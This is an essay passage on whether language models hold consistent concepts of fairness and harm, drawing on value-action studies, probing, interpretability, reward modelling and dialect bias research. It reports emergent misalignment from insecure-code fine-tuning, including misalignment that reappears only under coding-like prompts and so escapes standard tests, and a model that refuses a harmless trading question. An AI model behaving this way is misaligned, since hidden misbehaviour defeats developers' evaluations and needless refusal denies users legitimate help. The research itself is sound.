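Bias is a narrow part of fairness. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared stated values with choices for a much wider range of values. It took 56 values from a psychological theory, including equality, loyalty and social power, and placed each in 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. Seven models rated their agreement with each value in each setting. In a separate task, they chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers averaged the answers to eight versions of the prompt for each task, and shuffled the order of the options in the action task.

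The models' statements and actions conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of 7,392 comparisons. A model that agreed at random 75 per cent of the time in both tasks would conflict with itself in 37.5 per cent of them, so the models were much more consistent than that, but far from perfectly consistent. The main results look worse. The researchers scored the match between statements and actions with the F1 measure, on which 1 is perfect, and the averages ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But they applied the measure to the rarer answer, "disagree", which made up only 20 to 30 per cent of responses, and they note that random answers would score about 0.3.

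For some models, the conflicts also ran mostly in one direction. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it. In 903 of its 1,106, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed the value and then chose the action against it. If these models had separate concepts for talk and action, one would expect the conflicts to depend on the value. Such lopsided totals could instead come from, for example, a tendency to use the lower end of a rating scale.

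Some of the conflicts depend on a concept that the model may not share. In one, a model agreed with loyalty in a religious setting but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them. Shen and colleagues count this as a conflict because the action was written to show a lack of loyalty, but plenty of loyal people would disagree. In another, a model rejected "social power" but was willing to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and keep everyone to the timelines, which many people would call managing. A language model generated the actions, and 27 annotators from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 and judged 88 per cent correct. So the labels are reasonable on the whole, but a model with a narrower concept of loyalty or power than the one behind the labels would seem to contradict itself even if it applied its own concept perfectly.

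In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed how much a result of this kind can depend on the answers a model is allowed to give. They ranked 16 values, including justice and protection, for each of 24 models, first by asking the model which of two values mattered more and then from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the two rankings with a coefficient that is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

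When they made Llama 3.1 405B choose every time, the coefficient was about 0.2, which suggests that its stated values were only weakly related to its choices. They then let it answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and ranked the values by the remaining answers. The coefficient rose to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the coefficient fell to around zero or below for many of the 24 models, because so few decisive answers remained.

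The models had not changed, so neither 0.2 nor 0.7 can simply be the size of the gap. The higher figure makes sense if forced choices add noise to the ranking, because a model with no view on whether justice outranks creativity has to pick one arbitrarily. But the models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the abstract questions, so a good match among the remaining answers doesn't show that a model has a complete ranking of values and follows it.

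A more basic problem with using such rankings to study concepts is that they measure priorities. A model's concept of justice determines which arrangements count as just, not whether the model puts justice above privacy. When Ann took £30 of the £40, she may have agreed that the division was unfair. A model could likewise apply the same concept of justice in both tasks but give it less weight in the dilemmas. The gap between its stated and revealed priorities would then be a weakness or inconsistency rather than evidence of two concepts of justice.

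A model's choice on a questionnaire also shows only what it says it would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 leading models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. The same design could be used to study fairness by having a model divide a budget between two departments instead of choosing a description of how it would divide it.

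### Giving the model a definition

When a model writes its own definition, both the definition and the model's verdicts probably reflect common usage, so agreement between them doesn't show whether the model is applying the definition or following usage. An experimenter can separate the two by supplying a definition that departs from usage and checking which the verdicts match. In 1955, Carnap imagined a similar setup, in which a robot receives a definition and a description of an individual and says whether the individual falls under the concept.

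In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) used GPT-4 in place of the robot. In each prompt, Allen gave GPT-4 a word, a definition and a short description from Wikipedia, and told it to argue from the definition alone. In a second prompt, Allen asked for a verdict and told GPT-4 to make it negative if there wasn't enough information. Allen then compared the verdicts with Wikidata, a public database of facts, and examined the mismatches.

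He used three definitions of "woman": the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s, one from a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, and Haslanger's, which makes subordination part of being a woman. He took 50 people whom Wikidata lists as female or as trans women and 50 whom it lists as male, non-binary or trans men. With Haslanger's definition, GPT-4's classifications matched Wikidata's for 97 of the 100 people. This gives a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of (0.97 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.94.

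Allen presents such figures as good performance, but matching ordinary usage is an odd measure of success for Haslanger's definition, since she didn't mean it to reproduce that usage. A short biography rarely indicates whether others subordinate its subject, yet GPT-4 classified 48 of the 50 as women despite instructions to answer "negative" when in doubt. It may have assumed that society subordinates women generally, a premise Haslanger might well accept, or it may have ignored the definition and followed ordinary usage. Both would produce the same verdicts, so we can't determine from this sample which occurred.

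The results for "planet" are more revealing. Allen used the definition that the International Astronomical Union adopted in August 2006, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun. GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 objects he drew from Wikidata's planets. Since the Sun has only eight planets, around 40 of those verdicts must have contradicted the definition as written. The one object it rejected was a brown dwarf, a body too large to be a planet and too small to be a star. One reason it gave was that nothing in the description indicated that the object orbited the Sun. GPT-4 seems to have followed ordinary usage, or read "the Sun" charitably as "its star", unless it had another reason to reject an object.

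Mismatches can also come from the database. Allen attributed five of the nine errors for "woman" across the three definitions to Wikidata, which had recorded two people's gender in a way that contradicted their Wikipedia descriptions. In three of the 18 errors overall, GPT-4's verdict contradicted the argument it had just written. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen proposes using the method in the other direction, to correct a database so that it fits an improved definition, which might gradually change how the database's users apply the word.

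Newer models may follow a stipulated definition more strictly than GPT-4, and they also differ from one another. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave AI agents information about people's preferences as written instructions and as past choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instructions more often than GPT did. The employer with his handbook and his payroll might therefore get different salaries from two chatbots, even if they understood "fair" equally well.

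Including a model's stated principles in its prompt doesn't reliably make it act on them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values in its system prompt and ran the dilemmas again. A few small models became more consistent, many became less so, and the Claude models consistently got worse. If the models had been inconsistent only because the ranking was missing from the prompt, adding it should have helped.

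### A test for "fair"

None of these experiments has a model define "fair" and then say which cases are fair, but together they show how an experiment could do this. Suppose a model defines fair pay as equal pay for equal work. An experimenter shows it 200 pairs of people who do the same job on different salaries, and in half the pairs the lower-paid person has complained. The model calls the pay unfair in 95 of the 100 pairs with a complaint and in 30 of the 100 without one. Its definition conflicts with 75 of the 200 verdicts, while the employer's concept, "pay nobody complains about", conflicts with only 35.

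The 70 approvals of unequal pay are the ones that need explaining, and each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| If the approvals come from | then | Similar check |
|---|---|---|
| the wording | they should change when the experimenter rephrases the question or allows "it depends" | Bai and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, Mahajan and colleagues |
| a question about something else | they should disappear when the question uses the word "fair" | Mancoridis and colleagues, who named the concept in each task |
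| a mistake | they should reverse when the model sees its verdict again or has the definition beside the case | *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Allen |
| a second concept | they should survive all of this and turn up in new pairs that differ only in whether anyone complained | Mancoridis and colleagues, in part, by testing whether models recognised their own examples |

The experimenter should report how the verdicts vary between wordings as well as their average. If a model approves of a salary in four versions of a question and rejects it in the other four, the average looks like a moderate opinion, even though the model has no stable verdict on that salary.

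She should also ask separately whether the two people do the same work. The model may have approved the unequal salaries because it wrongly took a silent employee's job to be easier, in which case it applied its definition to a false belief. But the answer can depend on its consequences. People were less willing to call a dog large when that meant the dog was breaking a rule, and a model trained on what people write may be less likely to call two jobs equal when that makes somebody's pay unfair.

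If the approvals persist through every check, the experimenter can predict that the model will keep approving low pay for people who don't complain. She can predict this whether she calls the pattern a second concept of fairness or a consistent error in applying the first.

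## Does a model learn one concept of harm or several?

Some people count only bodily injury as harm, while others also count insults. A language model trained on both groups' writing might average their usage into one vague concept. It might instead learn both concepts, along with the signs that show which one a writer is using.

### The argument from prediction

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever comes next in a text. When a writer is about to say whether an insult was harmful, the best prediction depends on who is writing. A model therefore predicts better if it represents whose usage of "harmful" it is continuing.

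Suppose 60 per cent of writers call only bodily injury harmful (narrow users), and the other 40 per cent always call insults harmful too (broad users). With no information about the writer, a model should give a probability of 0.4 that the writer will call an insult harmful. Suppose also that 90 per cent of broad users and 10 per cent of narrow users use a certain phrase. Out of every 100 writers, 36 broad users and 6 narrow users will use it, so after the phrase appears, the probability should rise to 36/42, or about 0.86. Only 4 of the 58 writers who don't use the phrase are broad users, so without it the probability should fall to about 0.07.

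The usual measure of a model's error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what came next. On these verdicts, a model that always predicts 0.4 has an average error of 0.97 bits, and one that uses the phrase averages 0.46 bits. Training pushes the model towards the smaller error, and a model that reaches it has learned which concept goes with which context.

The writer's earlier verdicts can also be a cue. In this example, a writer who has called one insult harmful is certain to call the next one harmful. If everyone instead shared a single vague concept and called each insult harmful 40 per cent of the time, the first verdict would not help predict the second. So we can use text to distinguish two concepts from one vague concept, much as we can use repeated dissent by the same annotators.

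The argument also applies to the manifest and operative concepts. The best continuation of "Fair pay is" in the employer's handbook is "equal pay for equal work", while the best continuation of his conversation over dinner is a complaint about his rival's grumbling cleaners. A model that predicted both perfectly would define fair pay in one way and apply it in another.

However, the argument shows only what would reduce the error, and a particular training run may not find it. If verdicts on insults are rare, half a bit on each is a small gain compared with what a model gets from learning grammar, and a small model may learn only the average. The model also doesn't need to store two separate concepts, since it could have one rule that counts insults as harmful after certain phrases. I don't think it matters much whether we call that two concepts or one concept that varies with context. Either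 way, whether the model counts insults as harmful depends on the context.

### Reproducing a group's usage

There is good evidence that models adjust their predictions to the kind of text they are continuing. In an experiment reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers gave the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different questions. One question asked for the next word, which depended on a property of the passage such as its dialect, register or tense. The other asked the model to name the property. The predicted words always fitted the property. But in an example about tense, "past" was among the words the model was internally disposed to produce only when the question asked when the events took place. So a model can follow a feature of someone's usage without being internally disposed to name it.

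A user can also ask for a particular community's usage. Languages are the simplest example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that the same internal features were central to the computation in all three languages, and other features tracked the language of the text. When they replaced the features for one language with those for another, the model gave the answer in the new language.

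This shows that a model can combine a shared meaning with information about who is speaking. But "large" and "grand" mean much the same thing, so the model changed the word and kept the concept, whereas people who use "harm" narrowly or broadly share the word and differ over what it covers. Allen's experiment with three definitions of "woman" is closer to the case of "harm", but GPT-4's verdicts there could often have come from ordinary usage.

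A direct test would be to ask a model to label comments as a member of some group would, and compare its labels with those of real members. The comparison should cover how often members disagree as well as which label most of them choose. Suppose 70 per cent of the group call an insult harmful. If the model answers "harmful" 100 times out of 100, it matches the majority but misses the disagreement within the group. The model may also reproduce a caricature of the group, because much of the text about a group is written by outsiders.

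### Representations of harm inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment it processes. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal states of three fairly small chat models (7 or 8 billion parameters each) at the last token of the user's request, and again after the markers that separate the request from the reply. The states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first point, and mainly by whether the model was going to refuse at the second. One of the models refused "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about trading. The states for harmless requests that were refused,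 like this one, mostly fell among those for harmless requests at the first point and among those for refused requests at the second.

The researchers then subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction". They found a refusal direction in a similar way. To test whether the two directions had different effects, they added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the internal states for harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answers began to change from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". So these models represented harm at least partly separately from refusal.

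Zhao and colleagues also computed separate directions for categories of risk and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In one model, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories. The corresponding figure for the refusal directions was 0.89. This doesn't show that the model has several concepts of harm, because requests about hate and requests about fraud also differ in subject, and the subtraction doesn't remove that difference. A model that distinguishes several kinds of harm may also have a single concept of harm, just as someone who can tell a poodle from a greyhound may have a single concept of a dog.

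Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns about many separate categories of harm in pretraining and that later training connects them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features that respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, mostly in the sort of text used for pretraining. These features feed into more general ones that respond when a user makes a harmful request. When the researchers looked for features using pretraining text alone, they found very few related to refusal.

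If post-training does build a general concept, it may be a concept of harmful *requests* rather than of harm. A request for an article about an earthquake is harmless, even though earthquakes cause harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, though it will advertise either one alone. Studying the features behind that refusal would tell us little about whether the model counts an insult as harming someone.

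### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a simple rule for detecting a concept in a model's internal states, and the harmfulness direction can serve as one. Researchers usually build probes from labelled examples, so a probe reflects the labellers' concept.

Suppose a model's internal state has just two numbers. The first is 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for an insult and 0 otherwise. We show the model 100 threats, 100 insults and 100 recipes. Narrow labellers call only the threats harmful, so the average harmful state is (1, 0), the average harmless state is (0, 0.5), and the difference between them is (1, −0.5). Broad labellers call the insults harmful too, so their average harmful state is (0.5, 0.5), their average harmless state is (0, 0), and the difference is (0.5, 0.5).

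To score a post, we multiply its two numbers by the corresponding numbers in the direction and add the results.

| Post | Score with narrow labels | Score with broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 | 0.5 |
| Insult | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 |

With a suitable threshold, each probe reproduces its own labellers' verdicts perfectly. Both probes use the same model, which contains enough information for either concept. A probe's accuracy therefore shows that a model represents the differences the labellers cared about, but not that the model itself uses the same boundary as they do.

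Zhao and colleagues took most of their harmless requests from a collection of ordinary instructions, and their harmful ones from public collections that other researchers had compiled to test chatbots. Their direction is therefore based on those researchers' idea of a harmful request. The question about trading shows that the direction doesn't simply respond to violent words, and the experiments with "Certainly" and "No" show that it affects the model's answers. But almost everyone agrees about which of these requests are harmful, so the results don't show where the model would put an insult that people with narrow and broad concepts of harm classify differently.

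We could build the probe from agreed cases only and then apply it to the disputed ones, but its scores would depend largely on which clear cases we chose, as in Diaz-Leon's example of parents. Here, threats and recipes alone give the direction (1, 0), which scores an insult at 0, the same as a recipe, because we started with threats.

### Describing a method and using one

A model's account of how it decides what is harmful may be wrong, though asking for one seems easier than examining its internal states. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

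Lindsey and colleagues say the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. It could likewise learn to define "harm" from people who define the word, and to sort cases from people who apply it.

Still, both methods in the addition example give 95. As long as they also agree on every other sum, they differ only in how they get there, which is not a gap between a manifest and an operative concept. Similarly, a woman may think she recognises her neighbours by their faces when she really goes by their walk, and still identify the right people. A model's mistaken account of how it judges harm shows a difference in extension only if the standard it describes and the process it uses disagree about some cases. The example also doesn't show how common such mistaken accounts are. The researchers say their method gave them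 satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some idea of how much of a concept a model can report. For every word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce it at some point. Across various concepts, a few of these directions typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a concept's internal representation.

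They tested it by asking the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of the representation of, say, soccer with the corresponding part for rugby. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the small part tied to words, but in only 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

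When a model explains what it means by "harm", it may draw on a small part of what it represents about harm. The rest may still classify the same things as harmful, and a small share of the variation can matter a great deal. The same researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without any interruption, and largely reverted when they removed the representations the training had added. What a model is disposed to say about its principles can therefore affect what it does.

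### Representing a concept and being governed by it

A historian can predict whom a seventeenth-century court would have convicted of witchcraft without believing that anyone is a witch. Likewise, a model may represent one concept of harm because some writers use it, while a different concept determines the model's own behaviour. A concept *governs* a model's behaviour to the extent that changing whether the model applies it to a case changes what the model does. By this standard, the harmfulness direction studied by Zhao and colleagues governed refusals much more in Llama 3 than in Llama 2 or Qwen2. Pushing harmless requests along this direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of them, but affected the other two models much less.

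Training can change which of a model's representations governs its behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues showed that *fine-tuning* a model (training it further) on code with security flaws could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that later researchers produced the same effect with other data, such as bad medical advice.

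*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment with two GPT models and two Qwen models. The researchers trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers. Training on insecure code lowered the scores in all four.

These models probably did not learn a new concept of harm from examples of bad code. The argument from prediction suggests that they came to treat a kind of writer they already represented as more probable. Insecure code is evidence that its writer may be careless or malicious, so training can make such code more probable by making that kind of writer more probable everywhere. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites studies that support this account. Some identified internal features for a persona, or character, that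 helped cause the misconduct, and another found that adopting a broad persona was the easier solution for a model to learn. Training on harmless data, such as outdated names for birds, can also shift a model's apparent identity.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misconduct varies from question to question. A model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. This suggests that the training partly drew on distinctions the model already had.

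Context can also determine whether the misconduct appears. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When the researchers added instructions that resembled the coding data, it again showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight. A developer who ran only the standard test would conclude that the later training had repaired the model.

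These experiments measure conduct, and a model can behave badly while still having a good concept of harm. If a misaligned model recommends something dangerous and then correctly classifies the recommendation as harmful, it still represents the concept, but the concept no longer governs its advice. If it classifies the advice as harmless, its concept may have changed too, or the same persona may be governing both answers. Researchers also dispute how far the results apply to ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in ordinary data.

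### Wentworth's "Alignment By Default"

*Alignment By Default* (2020), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that if a model learns a good concept of human values while learning to predict, developers might need only a little more training to make that concept guide its behaviour. Wentworth gave the whole approach only about a 10 per cent chance of working in the short term.

Wentworth argued that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a simple representation of human values. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could easily find the values in it. The same is true of a simulated forest and its trees. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often have a simple internal representation of trees. Wentworth explained this by saying that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information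 about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to a distant observer, so a network with limited capacity does better to keep the summary. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values too.

The next step is to train the system on data about what people want. Such data is only a proxy for their values, and a system that learned the proxy perfectly would also learn its flaws. Wentworth hoped that using the representation of human values it already had would be easier for the system than learning the proxy. He put the chance of this at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming the representation existed. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that it did gives 7 to 14 per cent, which fits his overall estimate.

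His main worry about this step was that the system might model the process that produced the data. Suppose annotators share a sound concept of harm but regularly miss sarcasm and so mislabel 5 per cent of comments. A system that applied their concept correctly would fit 95 per cent of the labels, while one that also copied their mistakes would fit them all. On average, the two would differ on one comment in 20, which training may not pick up, but in 10,000 they would differ on 500, all of them sarcastic. The data therefore has to be good enough to identify people's values but too poor to reveal how the annotators work. Wentworth conceded that such data may not exist.

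The argument from prediction makes this problem worse. A model trained on what many groups say about harm probably already represents how each of them uses the word. It could adopt the usage of whichever group the annotators most resemble, instead of learning the annotators' habits from scratch. With so many groups, one group's usage is likely to fit the labels very well, and it will often fit them better than the concept Wentworth hoped the model would use.

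Harm may also not have a single natural abstraction. Wentworth's idea resembles Haslanger's objective types and faces a similar difficulty, because bodily injury and the broader category that includes insults may each be a useful summary, and each helps predict what the people who use it will say. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction, which is some evidence that a model can represent harm simply, but this doesn't settle which of these concepts the model would use after further training. Even if the model started with the annotators' sound concept, its labels for the sarcastic comments would differ from theirs, and training would correct each difference as an error.

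## What do human feedback and written principles change?

During post-training, a model can pick up more than annotators' mistakes about sarcasm. The developers' guidelines, the raters' comparisons and the reward model trained on those comparisons can each introduce a different concept of harm or fairness, and any of these concepts may differ from the target concept.

### From guidelines to a reward model

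Developers begin with guidelines. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, discuss a set from 2022 that forbids "harmful generalising statements about groups of people". A rule like this expresses the concept of harm the developer professes, perhaps after some thought about what that concept ought to be. But it doesn't define "harmful", so the people who apply it have to rely on their own concept of harm.

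Raters apply the rule by comparing answers. In an example from Rudolph and colleagues, a model predicts whether a coach will pick Jan or Joe for a basketball team and explains why. One answer discusses each person's physical abilities, while another cites the fact that women are shorter than men on average. A rater who follows the guidelines should prefer the first answer.

Comparisons show how raters distinguish better answers from worse ones in practice, rather than how they distinguish fair decisions from unfair ones. A rater may prefer an answer because it is shorter or sounds more confident. Raters may also depart from the guidelines without noticing, as did the people who were reluctant to call a dog large when that meant it was breaking a rule.

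The developers then train the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. They commonly fit the scores so that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If 70 per cent of raters prefer an answer that calls a certain salary unfair to one that calls it fair, the first answer's score should be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

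Finally, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for departing from its earlier answers. If the penalty has weight β, the best trade-off multiplies the model's earlier odds of calling the salary unfair by e^(0.85/β). Suppose the model used to give both answers equally often. With β = 1, it will call the salary unfair 70 per cent of the time, as the raters would. With β = 0.1, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, so a low β practically removes the minority's view of fair pay from the model's answers.

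The reward model also has to score answers about cases that no rater saw. If every underpaid employee in the comparisons had complained, a reward model that penalises unequal pay and one that penalises pay that people complain about would predict the raters' choices equally well. But they would give different scores when an underpaid employee keeps quiet. Reward models can also learn preferences that no developer is likely to have asked for. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored text in African American English lower and were about 4 per cent less accurate on it.

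### Prototypes and three types of bias

Rudolph and colleagues see removing bias from language models as a tool for *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate improvement of the concepts people use. They divide this work into identifying the operative concept, deciding on a target concept, and getting people to adopt it. They think language models can help reveal the operative concept and spread the target concept.

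On this account, models reveal concepts through *prototypes*, which are sets of weighted typical features. The prototype of an apple might be 70 per cent red, 25 per cent green and 5 per cent yellow. A model that has learned from enough text about apples should give the three words roughly those probabilities when it completes "Apples are the colour". Its probabilities are therefore evidence of the concept shared by the people who wrote the text.

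A prototype need not determine what a concept covers. Rudolph and colleagues allow that a concept may also have a definition that does this. Someone can agree that men who nurse are nurses and still mistake a male nurse for a doctor. A skewed prototype can therefore lead people to misapply a concept, but it doesn't prove that the operative concept covers the wrong things. If the typical unfair wage in a model's training text is one that somebody complained about, the model may overlook unfair wages that nobody complains about, even if its definition of fairness is good.

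Prototypes give rise to generalisations, such as "nurses are women", and these can be biased. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, Rudolph and colleagues treat bias roughly as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. They distinguish three types:

- **False generalisations.** About 85 per cent of nurses in the United States are women. A model that used female pronouns for nurses 95 per cent of the time would get the facts wrong.
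- **True but fragile generalisations.** A model that used female pronouns 85 per cent of the time would match the facts, but the facts depend on social arrangements that could change. Similarly, if elderly Americans were generally bad with computers, it would be risky to conclude that Jan, who is elderly and has just arrived from Europe, is bad with them too.
- **True and robust generalisations that are still objectionable to use.** Women are shorter than men on average, for reasons that are partly biological. A coach who leaves Jan out of the basketball team on that basis treats her unfairly, because she may be tall or play well.

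Removing a false generalisation only requires better statistics, but what to do about a true one depends on how the model will be used. A model estimating how many women's uniforms a hospital needs should use the figure of 85 per cent. A developer who wants children's stories to show that men can be nurses might prefer 50 per cent. Rudolph and colleagues claim only that somebody has to choose, not that developers should remove every true generalisation. Older techniques made the need to choose obvious. For example, a researcher had to decide that gender was the bias to remove before retraining a model on text with the pronouns swapped. Human feedback generalises further, but someone still chooses the rules and the prompts on which raters judge the model.

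Rudolph and colleagues expect human feedback to reduce all three types of bias, since a rule against harmful generalisations also covers true ones. This is plausible for bias in the reasons a model gives, as with Jan and Joe, but less so for bias that appears only across many answers. GPT-4, for example, kept assigning Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one, and a rater who saw any one of those answers would have found no generalisation to mark down. Rudolph and colleagues also report that ChatGPT tended to take "she" to mean the nurse rather than the doctor, even where this made no sense in context.

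### Does internet text represent ordinary speech?

A model's prototypes are evidence of a community's concepts only if the model's training text resembles the way the community talks. Rudolph and colleagues think internet text is probably a good approximation, because studies have found similar biases in models and in people. But some communities contribute very little of the text. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. What a model learns about its speakers may therefore come mostly from what other people write about them. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) mentions online parodies of the dialect as a drastic example.

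Abdullah and Orji (2026) provide indirect evidence of the shortage in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly, for ten models and 260 sentences in four varieties of English. The average was 71 for standard American English, 46 for standard Nigerian English, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin and 243 for African American English. Rarity in the training text would explain this pattern, but it may not be the only cause. The African American English sentences were real tweets, and the standard American versions were rewritings of them that probably had more regular spelling.

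The similarity between models' and people's biases is also less reassuring than it seems. Hofmann and colleagues compared models' associations with African American English to the stereotypes of African Americans that people reported in surveys from 1933 to 2012. The models' associations were closest to the 1933 answers, and their agreement with the 2012 answers was almost at chance level. Perhaps the training text preserves attitudes that people have since given up, or perhaps people still held them in 2012 but no longer admitted it. If they were hiding their attitudes, the text would be better evidence of the operative concept than the survey. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, partly because the surveys named a race while the models were given only a dialect.

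The claim that internet text represents ordinary speech is therefore safer for associations that nearly everyone shares, such as the one between nurses and women, than for how a particular community judges fairness or harm. The claim is also about what people say, not what they do, so it doesn't cover the many pay decisions that nobody writes about.

### From models back to speakers

Rudolph and colleagues argue that models can change people's concepts even if internet text is unrepresentative, because so many people now read what models write. Left alone, a model may amplify disparities in its training data. They cite an image collection in which cooking was 33 per cent more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on it that increased the disparity to 68 per cent. They expect improved output to influence readers much as improved media portrayals do.

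Neufeld (2024) is more pessimistic. In *Engineering Social Concepts*, she argues that, on the leading psychological theories of concepts, the parts of a concept that produce stereotypes are sensitive to the statistics of people's surroundings. If so, people won't stop picturing nurses as women until more nurses are men.

But what people read is also part of their surroundings. Suppose someone meets 100 nurses, 85 of them women, and reads about 100 more in a chatbot's stories, 50 of them women. If she gives every nurse equal weight, women make up 67.5 per cent of her examples. If she reads about only 10, five of them women, the figure is about 82 per cent. So even if prototypes track statistics, models could change them, but only if people get a large share of their examples from models and give fictional nurses as much weight as real ones. The comparison with the media makes some influence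 likely but doesn't show how large it is.

Changing prototypes has one advantage over changing definitions. If semantic externalism is true, speakers have little control over what their words mean, but Rudolph and colleagues point out that the examples that come to mind can still be changed. They also worry that the few companies able to train the largest models would have most of the influence over those examples.

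### Prejudice about dialect

Research on dialect gives the clearest evidence of what human feedback can leave unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 language models tweets in African American English or standard American English and measured how strongly each model associated various adjectives with the writer. Many of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one starting "I be so happy" and another starting "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers called these associations *covert* and compared them with the *overt* ones that models showed when a prompt named African Americans.

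To find out what human feedback changed, one study compared GPT-3, trained without it, with GPT-3.5, trained with it. For each model, it took the five adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans (overt) and the five most strongly associated with their dialect (covert), then averaged how favourably people had rated each set on a scale from −2 to 2. The overt average rose from −0.22 to 1.05, as words like "aggressive" and "lazy" were replaced by words like "brilliant" and "passionate". The covert average moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance, and GPT-3.5's covert list still included "lazy", "dirty" and "rude".

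These associations also affected decisions. In made-up trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove overt racism because people know about it, while covert racism remains because few people look for it.

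GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now old models, and they may have differed in more than human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by training the small models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves. They used several training methods and collections of comparisons, including Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. None of these changed the overall pattern of covert associations much, though the overt ones were easier to shift. Translating the comparisons into African American English didn't remove the pattern either. Before this training, though, Llama 3 associated African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones.

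Sun and colleagues found that alignment training made models reject overt stereotypes but also made their associations more biased. The base version of Llama 3 70B agreed with statements linking "black" to negative things, guilt or weapons 49.6 per cent of the time, and the post-trained version agreed 8.1 per cent of the time. But when the two versions had to pair "black" and "white" with such words, the share of biased pairings rose from 64.1 per cent before post-training to 91.4 per cent after it, where random pairing would give 50 per cent. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the post-trained model's biased share was only 38.5 per cent.

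This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that the post-trained model tends to read "black" and "white" as colours. They tested the explanation on the smaller Llama 3 8B by replacing its internal states for the two words with states from a prompt that was clearly about race. The biased share fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, which supports the explanation, but it remained well above 50 per cent.

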